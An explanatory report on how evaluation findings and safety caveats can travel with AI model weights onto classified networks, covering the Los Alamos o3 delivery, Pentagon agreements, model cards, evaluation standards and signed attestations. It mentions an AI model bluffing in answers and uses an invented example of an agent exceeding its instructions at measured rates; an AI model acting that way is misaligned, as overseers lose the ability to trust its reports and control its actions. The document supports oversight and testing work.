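# Preserving safety caveats when AI model weights and evaluations cross security boundaries

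## What crosses a security boundary with an AI model, and what stays behind?

Governments now run commercial AI models on networks that have no open connection to the internet. A company trains and tests a model in one place, and soldiers, intelligence analysts or weapons scientists use it in another, where locks and clearance rules often keep out the people who tested it. The model is easy to move because it is a set of files that can be copied exactly. The testers' knowledge of its faults is spread across reports, spreadsheets, chat logs and people's memories, and it reaches the new users only if somebody decides to send it.

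### Weights, tests and safety caveats

The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or copy it again without contacting the developer. Security engineers therefore try to protect weights from theft and tampering. In a table of security controls for model weights, the research organisation RAND recommends encrypting them in storage and in transit, limiting access by role, keeping backups, and checking their integrity with hashes and digital signatures. It also recommends badges, guards and surveillance for the places that house them. No control in the table covers sending test findings with the weights. The closest is a central inventory of models in use, and RAND justifies that too as protection against unauthorised access and copying.

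Test findings come from evaluations, which are structured tests with a stated method and result, and from red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model fail or misbehave. An evaluation typically produces a score and a record of the test conditions. Red-teaming produces a list of attacks that worked, ideally with enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran one evaluation with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI supplied the models and the laboratory contributed the experimental design, which involved using *E. coli* bacteria to produce and purify insulin. The evaluation found that AI can help novices carry out complex biological experiments, for beneficial and potentially for malicious ends. Anyone relying on that finding also needs to know which model was tested, what other help the novices had, and whether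 the developer's safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring against harmful outputs) were active during the test.

A safety caveat is a recorded fact about a model's limits: a failure, a condition on a result, or a gap in what anyone tested. An invented example is "The model made up place names in one in twelve summaries of Persian text, and nobody has tried it on Pashto."

A use restriction is a rule about what people may do with the model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains real ones (the Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The company lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions of the "social credit" type. The contract's wording is narrower on the second, barring the model from independently directing autonomous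 weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. An analyst who knew every clause would still not know how often the model invents place names. The parties can also renegotiate a use restriction, but doing so doesn't change the model's failure rate. OpenAI and the department added language on surveillance within days of the first announcement. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that a dispute over similar terms with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ended with the Pentagon moving about 90% of its classified work to other models by September 2026.

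In security marking, "caveat" means a limit on who may see a document. A "no foreign nationals" marking on a test report forbids US staff to show it to allied officers. The marking applies to the report and has no bearing on how the model behaves. A single page can record that the model invents place names, forbid its use for target lists, and bear a marking that stops a British liaison officer who works with the same model every day from reading either statement.

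### Networks and levels

A security domain is a network or set of systems under one security policy and one classification level. The United States has three main levels, which the German broadcaster DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. The levels are based on the harm that disclosure could do to national security, from "damage" for confidential to "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. Where two domains connect, the less restricted one is called the low side and the more restricted one the high side. A guard, which is a device or service that inspects data, controls what may pass between them. An air gap means that the domains have no network connection, so people carry data across on disks or drives.

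The Pentagon also rates cloud services by "impact level". Level 2 covers public and low-sensitivity information, Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information that needs protection, and Level 6 covers secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) calls Level 7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

Controlled unclassified information is material, such as engineering data, that is not classified but that law or government policy requires its holders to protect. Contractors keep much of it on their own networks. A contractor might take weights from a developer's commercial cloud, tune them on its protected network, and deliver the result to an agency's network for secret information. The model would then have crossed two boundaries, and the group of people entitled to read the test reports would change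 at each one.

### Three directions of movement

Commercial models mostly move from the low side to the high side. The receiving organisation fears hostile code, so it checks them for malware and signs of tampering. In principle, the developer's whole test record could go with the weights, because a secret network can hold unclassified documents. If the record is left behind, it is more likely because nobody asked for it or the developer considered it commercially sensitive than because of secrecy.

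The developer can learn of findings from the classified network only if they go the other way, from the high side to the low side. Suppose the model fails on real intelligence reports in a way that no public test had revealed. In this direction, reviewers look for secrets and remove whatever readers on the low side may not see.

Material also moves between organisations at the same classification level, from one agency to another or from a contractor to its customer. Classification is less of a problem for these transfers. The reviewer checks whether the recipient is entitled to the material: whether the licence lets an agency pass on the weights, whether a confidentiality agreement covers the test reports, and whether the recipient needs the material for its work.

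None of these reviews is designed to check that the safety caveats are complete. A malware scan can pass a folder of weights that has no documentation. A search for secrets goes faster when the report is shorter. A lawyer reviewing the licence has little reason to open the red-team findings. This is an inference from the purpose of the reviews, and some transfer offices may ask for more than that purpose requires. An official must also authorise a system before people use it, and can demand test evidence. But even a long review may not test whether the system's answers are right. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing. A system can pass a security test, in the sense of resisting intruders and keeping its data in, and still often give wrong answers.

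### The delivery to Los Alamos

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with an armed escort and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The weights were to be installed on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Joshua Keating described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026 after he visited the laboratory that January. Keating describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the internet. Scientists there and at the two other main nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, reach the model from their desktop computers and use it much as anyone else uses a chatbot. Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high performance computing, told Keating that he was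 "surprised how fast people became dependent on it." More recently, Los Alamos has reported that use of the models on Venado is growing.

The laboratory's own announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), confirms that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network by late August 2025. It does not mention the briefcases, and its order of events differs from Vox's. The laboratory says Venado moved to the classified network and then began running o3. Vox reports that the weights came in May and that the machine moved to a secure network in August so that scientists could use it for weapons research.

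If Vox has the order right, o3's weights were already on the computer when it moved into the classified domain. Any documents that came in May were for a machine then doing general science, and a test record that is good enough for materials research may leave out what a weapons scientist most needs to know. A review on arrival would have happened three months before the move, too early to catch that omission.

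Neither account mentions test reports or a list of known failures among the things OpenAI delivered. This is only weak evidence that none were delivered, since a journalist might report the armed guards and not ask about paperwork. Los Alamos also seems to be a favourable case. OpenAI promised in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* to review use cases and to provide advice on AI safety from researchers with security clearances, and the laboratory has scientists who had already tested OpenAI's models. Most military units that receive a model will have neither that support nor such scientists. Even at Los Alamos, the announcement named "o1 or another o-series model" and the model that arrived was o3, so staff who had prepared by reading about o1 would have needed new results.

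A discussion on the forum LessWrong suggests what such results might have contained. When van der Weij shared passages from the Vox article in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, one commenter was more alarmed by o3's willingness to bluff than by the thought of AI escaping control. The commenter hoped that the laboratory had used o3 only for tasks whose answers people could verify. This is one user's untested impression. A physicist at Los Alamos can read the thread at home, but cannot paste a suspicious answer about plutonium into it and ask whether it is an example of the same bluffing. To recognise the failure, the laboratory needs a precise description of it inside the security boundary, where the answer is.

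### The Pentagon agreements of May 2026

A single delivery in 2025 became general policy a year later. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks, at both Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the developer of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement does not establish that the models had been deployed. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, and the Pentagon gave no dates for when the models would be available.

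The eight companies do different jobs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, distinguished developers of open-source and proprietary models from "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS". A model can therefore reach a secret network through a company that neither trained nor tested it. The safety caveats must then be passed on twice, from developer to host and from host to department.

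In February, OpenAI said that under its contract it deploys only through the cloud, runs and can update its own safeguards there, and has engineers and safety researchers with clearances "in the loop". If this works as described, people using the model can reach someone who knows the test results, which is more useful than most documents. However, this is OpenAI's own account of its contract, and the published text includes no promise to give the department the results themselves. If only a few cleared employees know the results, that knowledge is also lost when they leave.

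### What the public can see

The Pentagon's announcement contains no evaluation results, known limitations or account of testing. Its evidence of success is that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's separate AI platform for unclassified work, and had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Officials later cited user preference and speed, which can also be judged without checking whether a model's answers are correct. In September, according to Vincent, Michael said that users of Maven, a military data system built by the company Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both.

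The fullest public statement of what is missing is Warren (2026), a letter of July 6 from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Warren complains that the department has given neither Congress nor the public any meaningful details of its testing and safeguards. She requests the full terms agreed with all eight companies, the department's process for validating AI-generated targeting information, and the internal tests it uses to compare the accuracy of different companies' models for a given task. She also points out that one of the eight, Reflection, had yet to release any model publicly, so outsiders had no published tests of a released Reflection model to consult. Warren opposes much of what the department is doing with AI, so her list of requests is better evidence than her adjectives. She would have little need to demand these documents in an open letter if the department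 had already released them.

So the public record is mostly what the parties chose to announce, plus some reporting and complaints. A commenter in van der Weij's thread sensibly concluded that most of the relevant information about Los Alamos is probably classified, and that one should ask why officials made the rest public.

Measuring how many safety caveats are lost in a classified transfer would require a list of the failures the developer knew about when the weights left and a list of the failures the operators knew about after the weights arrived. Part of the first list is often public, because frontier developers publish system cards, which report a model's test results and limitations. The second list is on the classified side. The accounts of Los Alamos and of the May agreements do not compare the two lists, so they don't show whether any caveats were lost in either case, or how many.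 The argument that such losses are likely is based on how the transfers work and what their reviewers look for, which is weaker evidence than a count would be.

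## What must a safety caveat record to be usable by people who cannot ask its author?

A list of known failures helps people on a classified network only if they can act on each entry. Suppose the developer's list arrives with the weights and includes this line: "The agent may occasionally exceed its instructions, particularly when safeguards are reduced. Users should exercise appropriate oversight." (An agent is a model that carries out tasks step by step with little supervision.) The line is invented, but warnings like it are common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) criticises safety sections that warn of harmful content but give no test method, no observed failures and no conditions under which safety gets worse.

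A reader on an air-gapped network has only the record and can't ask the testers how often "occasionally" means, so its author has to answer the likely questions in advance.

### What the reader needs to know

The record should identify the exact version of the model, because names are unreliable. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combined public test results from many sources, in which one model might appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". Developers also test early builds that differ from the one they release. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), asks developers to state which builds they tested and, if none matches the released model, to estimate the difference in capability. For an isolated network, the record should also give the digest of the weights file, a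 short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signature can then tie the record to those weights.

The configuration is everything around the weights that affects the model's behaviour: numerical precision, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), tools and safeguards. Readers can't safely guess what a change of configuration will do. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards on than with them off, although safeguards would be expected to lower scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. They suggest that the extra training used to remove a model's refusals may also damage its abilities.

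An evaluation's method can hide a difference between two models. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) adds that SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI was not ignoring it. Even so, any staff at Los Alamos who had read about o1 before o3 arrived could have concluded from OpenAI's report that the two models were equally good at troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

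Recording the testing effort matters most when testers find nothing, because an afternoon of failed attacks is weaker evidence that a safeguard holds than six weeks of them. To illustrate their standard, McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example entry that lists 47 techniques for getting past a model's refusals and 240 hours of staff time.

The number of trials limits what a result with no failures can show. If an agent completes 20 tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 400 tasks without a failure, the upper limit falls to about 0.75%, which would still allow seven or eight failures a day in a unit that runs 1,000 tasks a day. The record therefore needs to give each result's number of trials and confidence interval, the range of true failure rates that fit the data.

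The record also needs to state what nobody tested and the conditions under which the result holds, such as the language and type of task. If it leaves out what nobody tested, the reader can't tell whether the testers tried Persian, for example, and found no problem, or never tried it.

A safety caveat must record who ran the test and when. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test) had results from only one party. Where several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different set-ups probably explain some of these differences, but a reader with one score from one tester cannot tell whether another tester would disagree. The date lets readers identify later attacks and model updates that the testers could not have known about.

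Finally, the record should list the changes that would make it void, such as new weights, a different system prompt or an added tool. An author who has no contact with the isolated network won't know when its staff make one of these changes, and can't send a retraction as an author on an open network could.

### Model cards since 2019

Many of these fields already appear in the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed in 2019. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) summarises the card as a structured document for a model's details, intended uses, evaluation conditions and limitations. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, keeps each card as a text file alongside the weights, so anyone who copies the whole folder to an isolated network copies the card too. However, developers may leave the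 sections on risks and limitations empty.

In the largest early study of model cards, most lacked completed limitations and evaluation sections. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of them, limitations in 17.4% and evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the rates were higher for limitations (39%) and evaluation (47%).

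Even a completed limitations section could be uninformative. Only 27.2% of these sections, or about one in twenty of all cards, discussed limits of the model itself. Among the top 100 models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". Such a statement is closer to a use restriction than to a safety caveat, since it does not describe how the model fails.

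More recent figures are hardly better. Erfan and colleagues used a tool to convert the public documentation of 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, into structured files. The tool found technical limitations for 16.74% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. The 16.74% is close to Liang's 17.4%, but Liang and colleagues used a different method, searching the model cards for sections, so the two figures don't establish a trend. The tool may also miss information, because it found a statement of intended use for none of the models, which is hard to believe.

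Chae and colleagues report a much more encouraging figure, with 75.2% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 having what they call safety-specific fields. They identified these fields by searching for keywords, though, so a passing mention of bias would count. In a smaller sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that many mentioned limitations but few described them in depth. The cards also used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. An office that wanted to extract every limitation automatically before a transfer would have trouble finding the right heading.

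Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in its model card. The developer's identity mattered more, so an agency may judge a model's documentation better by who wrote the card than by how many people use the model.

### STREAM and the system cards

System cards contain far more than a typical model card. STREAM is a checklist for finding what they still leave out. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is meant to measure, how the testers built and graded the test, the model version and safeguards tested, the results and their uncertainty, a comparison with human performance, and the interpretation of the results. A report can earn full, half or no credit for each criterion.

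Several of the standard's criteria suit isolated readers well, although it was written for public reports. If the testers did not try alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, the report must say so explicitly. It should also describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean, which a reader would otherwise learn about only by talking to the team. All the information must be in one document, and a report gets no credit for facts that readers must look up elsewhere. This matters on an air-gapped network, where readers cannot open web links.

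Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or the specific evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

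The gaps also varied from test to test. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but omitted human experts' scores, while the other two companies did the reverse.

Three reports are a small sample, and the scoring required judgement. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so current ones may well be better. But o3 is the model that went to Los Alamos, and its report was among the most detailed of its time.

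STREAM would still not be enough for a safety caveat like the one about the agent. It covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for red-teaming. A report can score well even if the test was badly designed, as long as it describes the test fully. None of the 28 criteria covers when a result stops applying. The closest one covers evidence that would have changed the original conclusion, but a local engineer needs to know whether adding a tool has made the result obsolete.

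### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards put in one place what a benchmark measures, how somebody ran it, and which model they ran it on, which are usually recorded separately. Ghosh and colleagues based the design on 52 papers and on interviews with technical and policy staff. Each score has a path through up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as listed by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

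The card shows whether the record has the settings needed to repeat the test, how much of a 28-field form is complete, who reported the score, and whether other reports of it are comparable. Readers can choose a research view, which lists the missing settings by name, or a summary view, which has a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Ghosh and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 public results and found that 96.5% of the distinct measurements lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat them. For tests of agents, the fields for the evaluation's plan and limits were always empty. Half the benchmarks had 10.7% or less of their form complete. The card's closest equivalent to an expiry notice is a field showing whether a model or benchmark is current, deprecated or superseded, and it was blank for every benchmark.

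Independent testers were somewhat better than developers at recording settings. Ghosh and colleagues compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both groups had reported results. On average, the independent testers' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' included none. Some of these gaps may come from how the data was collected. Part of it comes from leaderboards, so a setting that a developer recorded only in a long PDF could count as missing. An isolated reader who received only the leaderboard entry would still lack that setting.

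The code is open and organisations can run their own copy, so an agency could host the cards on a secret network and add its own results there.

### Fields that software can read

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the parts in a piece of software. CycloneDX, an Ecma International standard for these inventories, also covers machine-learning models and includes a model card. The card has sections for the model's parameters, quantitative analysis and "considerations", according to a listing on the software documentation site HexDocs. The quantitative section can hold a score with its confidence interval. Known failures go in the "technicalLimitations" field, a list of free-text statements.

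SPDX, a rival format, has an AI profile with its own free-text field for limitations and a safety-risk field that takes one of four grades, from low to serious. A grade is easy to sort and filter, but an engineer who reads "medium" cannot tell which safeguard was on during the test.

Both formats have room for a warning and a score, but neither requires the developer to link the warning to the score, or the score to the configuration that produced it. The vague sentence about the agent would therefore be a valid entry in either format.

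Erfan and colleagues' 97,940 files all contained every field that CycloneDX requires, but the average score for the model-card part was 19.5%. An office that checked only whether incoming files were valid would accept all of them. It could catch more gaps by agreeing extra compulsory fields with its suppliers. It could also use the unique serial number that CycloneDX recommends for each inventory, so that a later correction can cite the record it replaces.

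### The warning rewritten as a record

Suppose that behind the vague warning was a test of 400 tasks. With a safety filter on and no tools, the agent exceeded its instructions in 6 of them. With tools and the filter off, it did so in 44. The testers worked only in English. A full record might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The agent took an action that its instructions did not allow |
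| Model version | Agent model 4.1, build of 3 March 2026; digest of weights attached |
| Configuration A | Safety filter on, no tools |
| Configuration B | Safety filter off; file search, email and command line available |
| Same in A and B | 16-bit numerical precision; system prompt version 7, attached |
| Method and effort | 400 different office tasks, one run of each per configuration; two reviewers read every log; 60 staff hours; no attempt to provoke the failure |
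| Result in A | 6 of 400, or 1.5% (95% interval: 0.7% to 3.2%) |
| Result in B | 44 of 400, or 11% (95% interval: 8.3% to 14.4%) |
| Holds for | Office tasks in English, with cooperative users |
| Not tested | Tools with the filter on; no tools with the filter off; other languages; hostile instructions; intelligence reports |
| Tested by | The developer's safety team; no outside check |
| Date of test | 10 to 14 March 2026 |
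| Void if | Anyone changes the weights, precision, system prompt, filter or tools |
| Restricted annex | Logs of all 50 failures; held by the network's security officer |

"Occasionally" could describe the failure rate of either configuration, but at 1,000 tasks a day, the expected number of failures is 15 in configuration A and 110 in configuration B. The daily averages could be anywhere from 7 to 32 for A and from 83 to 144 for B. These intervals come from Wilson's formula for proportions and assume that the unit's tasks resemble those in the test. If each failure takes ten minutes to investigate, the unit needs two and a half hours of staff time a day for A and more than 18 for B, even if it knows which tasks to look at.

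The row on what nobody tested may matter more than the results. An intelligence unit might want tools with the filter on, and the developer didn't try that. The two tested configurations differ in both tools and filter, so the record doesn't show how much of the increase comes from each. The unit should expect close to 110 failures a day if the tools cause nearly all of the increase, or closer to 15 if the filter prevents nearly all of it. It would be sensible for the unit to test the missing combination locally, and the record has enough detail to do so.

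If the filter is a separate program on the developer's servers, it doesn't arrive with the weights, and configuration B is the better guide to the isolated installation. Neither rate applies to an analyst who works in Persian, so treating 1.5% as a rough estimate for that analyst would be a mistake.

### Attackers and busy readers

Such records could help attackers, mainly by revealing methods, since an exact prompt that defeats a filter will work for anyone who has it. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this, and their standard lets developers withhold hazardous details from a public report if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts in the report. A developer can also publish a sample question with the name of the pathogen removed.

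This works less well for isolated readers, who can't consult the independent body. A security officer who has to check whether the local filter stops an attack needs the attack itself. The hazardous material should therefore cross the boundary too, in an annex that only named staff can open. Sharing it on a network already cleared for secrets is easier than releasing it publicly. It is harder on a contractor's network, where the person tuning the model may not be entitled to open the annex.

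The short fields are less risky, though not harmless. A foreign intelligence service would want to know that a particular military agent exceeds its instructions in 11% of tasks. That is a good reason to restrict who sees the record, but the people who run the agent still need the number.

The other objection is that people don't read long records. Chae and colleagues cite work by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider on compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, which often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that model card readers are technically capable. That answer is fair for the engineer who installs a model but weaker for the busy analyst who uses it.

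Short compulsory fields with a restricted annex are a better answer, because readers can stop at the level of detail they need. There is little evidence that people will read them, though. Ghosh and colleagues report favourable comments on their cards from interviewees, but had yet to run systematic tests with users. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation and saw a moderate rise in downloads, but downloads don't show whether anyone read the limitations. Their experiment is better evidence of the effort involved, since each card of about 600 words took about 40 minutes to write. Describing a test that has already been run needn't take much longer. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria.

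A greater risk with compulsory fields is that people fill them with placeholders. In Erfan and colleagues' data, almost every file had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than a placeholder. Narrow questions make empty answers harder to give. Someone asked "How often does the failure occur?" can answer "rarely", but separate boxes for failures and trials require two numbers. "Not tested" should be an acceptable answer, because otherwise people who haven't run the test have a reason to bluff.

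Automation could help with the rest. Few of the model cards in Liang and colleagues' study had a section on environmental impact, but about 85% of those sections appeared to come from the software used to train the model. Test software could also fill in the version, precision, tools, safeguards, number of runs and date. The testers would then write only what the software can't record, such as what counts as a failure and what they didn't test.

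## How can a signature tie safety caveats to one exact set of weights?

The record of the agent's 400 office tasks identifies the model by name, build date and digest. Only the digest lets someone on an isolated network check whether the record describes the files they have. But a person who alters the weights can compute the new digest and write it into the record. To prevent this, the developer uses a private key to add a digital signature to the digest. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the digest hasn't changed since it was signed.

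Neither inspecting a model's weights nor checking its name is a substitute for a signature. Nobody can tell from the numbers in a model whether it is malicious, Mihai Maruseac explained in *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Maruseac leads the foundation's AI working group and works on security at OpenAI. Maruseac also said that security researchers have uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face under the name of Llama, which Meta develops.

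### Signing a folder of weights

The foundation's format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), treats a model as a folder of files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. The documentation of the signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), gives more of the procedure. (Sigstore is an open-source project that provides signing services.) It has five steps:

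1. The tool computes a digest for each file in the folder, for example with the SHA-256 algorithm. It can also split big files into pieces and compute a digest for each piece.
2. It lists every file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the signer's private key, so that one signature covers the whole list.
4. It writes the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them into a separate file, the signature bundle. The model's own files stay as they were.
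5. On arrival, the receiver's copy of the tool checks the signature, computes the digests again from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, explains why a model needs one signature covering all its parts. These may include weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. If each part had its own signature, receivers would have to collect and check them all, and the parts could stop matching one another.

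The coalition wants developers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It recommends that receivers verify the model straight after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. If weights travel on a disk through several offices, the most important check is the one made after the last copy, on the machine that will run them.

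OMS is in commercial use. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed all of its own models published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) also lists IBM and Cohere as adopters. Neither document mentions a classified network.

### Which keys OMS accepts, and what it doesn't cover yet

The default is "keyless" signing through Sigstore. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and records the signature in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. Google, which helped develop the signing library, prefers this method because developers don't have to guard a key for years. OMS also accepts certificates from an organisation's own authority, self-signed certificates and plain key pairs. Since version 1.1, signers can keep a P-256, P-384 or P-521 elliptic-curve private key on a hardware device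 such as a USB security key.

An agency with its own certificate authority could therefore sign models on a secret network without a new key system. It could also run a private copy of Sigstore, which version 1.1 supports. Sigstore's public log would be unsuitable for signatures made on the high side, because even an entry without content reveals that someone signed something and when.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, points out that P-256 elliptic-curve signatures are not resistant to quantum computers. An agency that builds P-256 keys into isolated machines now will have to replace them later.

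The larger gap for safety caveats is that the current OMS signature supports only integrity claims ("this model has this digest"). CoSAI distinguishes these from provenance claims ("this process made this model from these inputs") and property claims, such as a benchmark score. CoSAI expected later releases to support signed provenance statements. Sigstore's documentation describes storing model card information in the signed statement as a future idea.

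In July 2026, Maruseac said that version 2 of OMS should cover evaluation results and statements that one model is a compressed copy of another. The current format allows one claim per file, so a model with a long history could arrive with a few weight files and tens of signature files. The working group wanted a single file for all the claims but had not settled on its format. Version 1.2 was due "soon", but version 2 could not come out until the single file worked. C2PA, a standard best known for tracing the origin of images and video, offers a different signed manifest for models. It has not solved the problem either, because C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* leaves the linking of model cards to future guidance.

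### Inside the folder or alongside it

A developer can already protect a safety caveat by putting it in the model card before signing the folder. The signing tool computes a digest for every file except those belonging to the version-control system Git, so the manifest includes the card's digest along with those of the weights. If someone changes "44 of 400" to "4 of 400", or deletes the card, the check fails.

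The protection works only if the receiver checks the whole folder. Separate digests let receivers verify just the components they use, which CoSAI mentions as an advantage. But an engineer who verified only the weights could fail to notice that the card was missing.

A signed card is awkward to correct. Suppose the developer learns that one of the six failures with the safety filter on was a grading error. Changing the card changes its digest, so the developer has to sign a new manifest and get both the card and the new bundle across the boundary, though the weights don't have to be sent again. An engineer on the classified side who finds a new failure can't add it to the card without breaking the developer's signature, and would have to sign the changed folder with a local key. Software that filters documents at the boundary can also break the signature, as can leaving out a file for a legitimate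 reason, such as when a contractor is allowed to have the weights but not the restricted annex with the failure logs.

The alternative is a separate attestation file that identifies the weights by their digest. The developer can then issue a corrected attestation without changing the folder. Others can add their own attestations, including an outside tester or the intelligence unit that tests the missing combination of tools with the filter on. The annex can have its own attestation and list of readers.

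But a separate file is easy to leave behind. The folder's signature doesn't refer to it, so the folder passes the check even if all its attestations are missing. An outdated attestation's signature also stays valid after the corrected one arrives, and withdrawing the attestation takes a separate procedure.

CoSAI suggests computing one "root" digest for the entire model, which makes the model easy to refer to in other documents. If the root digest includes the model card, however, correcting a spelling mistake in the card produces a new root digest, and every attestation that names the old one no longer matches the model. When the designs are combined, it is therefore safer for the attestation to name only the digests of the weights files. The card in the folder can then hold the facts least likely to change and a sentence telling readers that further attestations exist.

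### The 400-task record as an attestation

OMS builds its signature on in-toto, an open format for statements about how people made or tested a piece of software. The same format can hold the 400-task record:

| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | The weights files of agent model 4.1, each with its SHA-256 digest |
| Claim type | Safety evaluation record, version 1 |
| Claim | 6 failures in 400 tasks in configuration A and 44 in 400 in configuration B; digests of the system prompt, filter and tool settings; what nobody tested; dates; changes that void the result; digest of the restricted logs |
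| Signer | The developer's safety team, identified by its certificate |

The subject ties the record to the weights. When the model arrives, the receiver's software computes the digests of the files and looks for attestations that list those digests. If a contractor has tuned the model in the meantime, the digests differ and the record doesn't match. That is the correct result, because nobody ran the 400 tasks on the tuned version.

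The claim type is a label that software uses to interpret the claim. Developers and agencies would have to agree on it, since a tool that doesn't recognise the label can't interpret the claim. Maruseac mentioned this as a problem for the planned single file.

The signer's name is outside the statement, in an envelope that holds both the statement and the signature, so an agency can set a rule about whose statements it accepts, such as "evaluations from the developer's safety team or the national testing institute". It makes sense for the safety team to have a separate key from the one that signs releases, so that a release manager under pressure can't sign a test record on the team's behalf.

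An attestation's subject can match even when its result doesn't apply. Configurations A and B have identical weights, so the attestation matches both. Software that compares only the weights could display a green tick beside "1.5%" on a machine that runs without the filter. To prevent this, the software would also have to compare the digests of the system prompt, filter and tool settings with what is installed. The working group's plan to sign agents' instruction files as well as models would make that comparison easier.

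### Running the evaluation inside attested hardware

A signed record shows that the safety team stands by "6 of 400", but the team could still have mistyped the number or made it up. One way to rule out both is to have the computer that runs the test produce the evidence.

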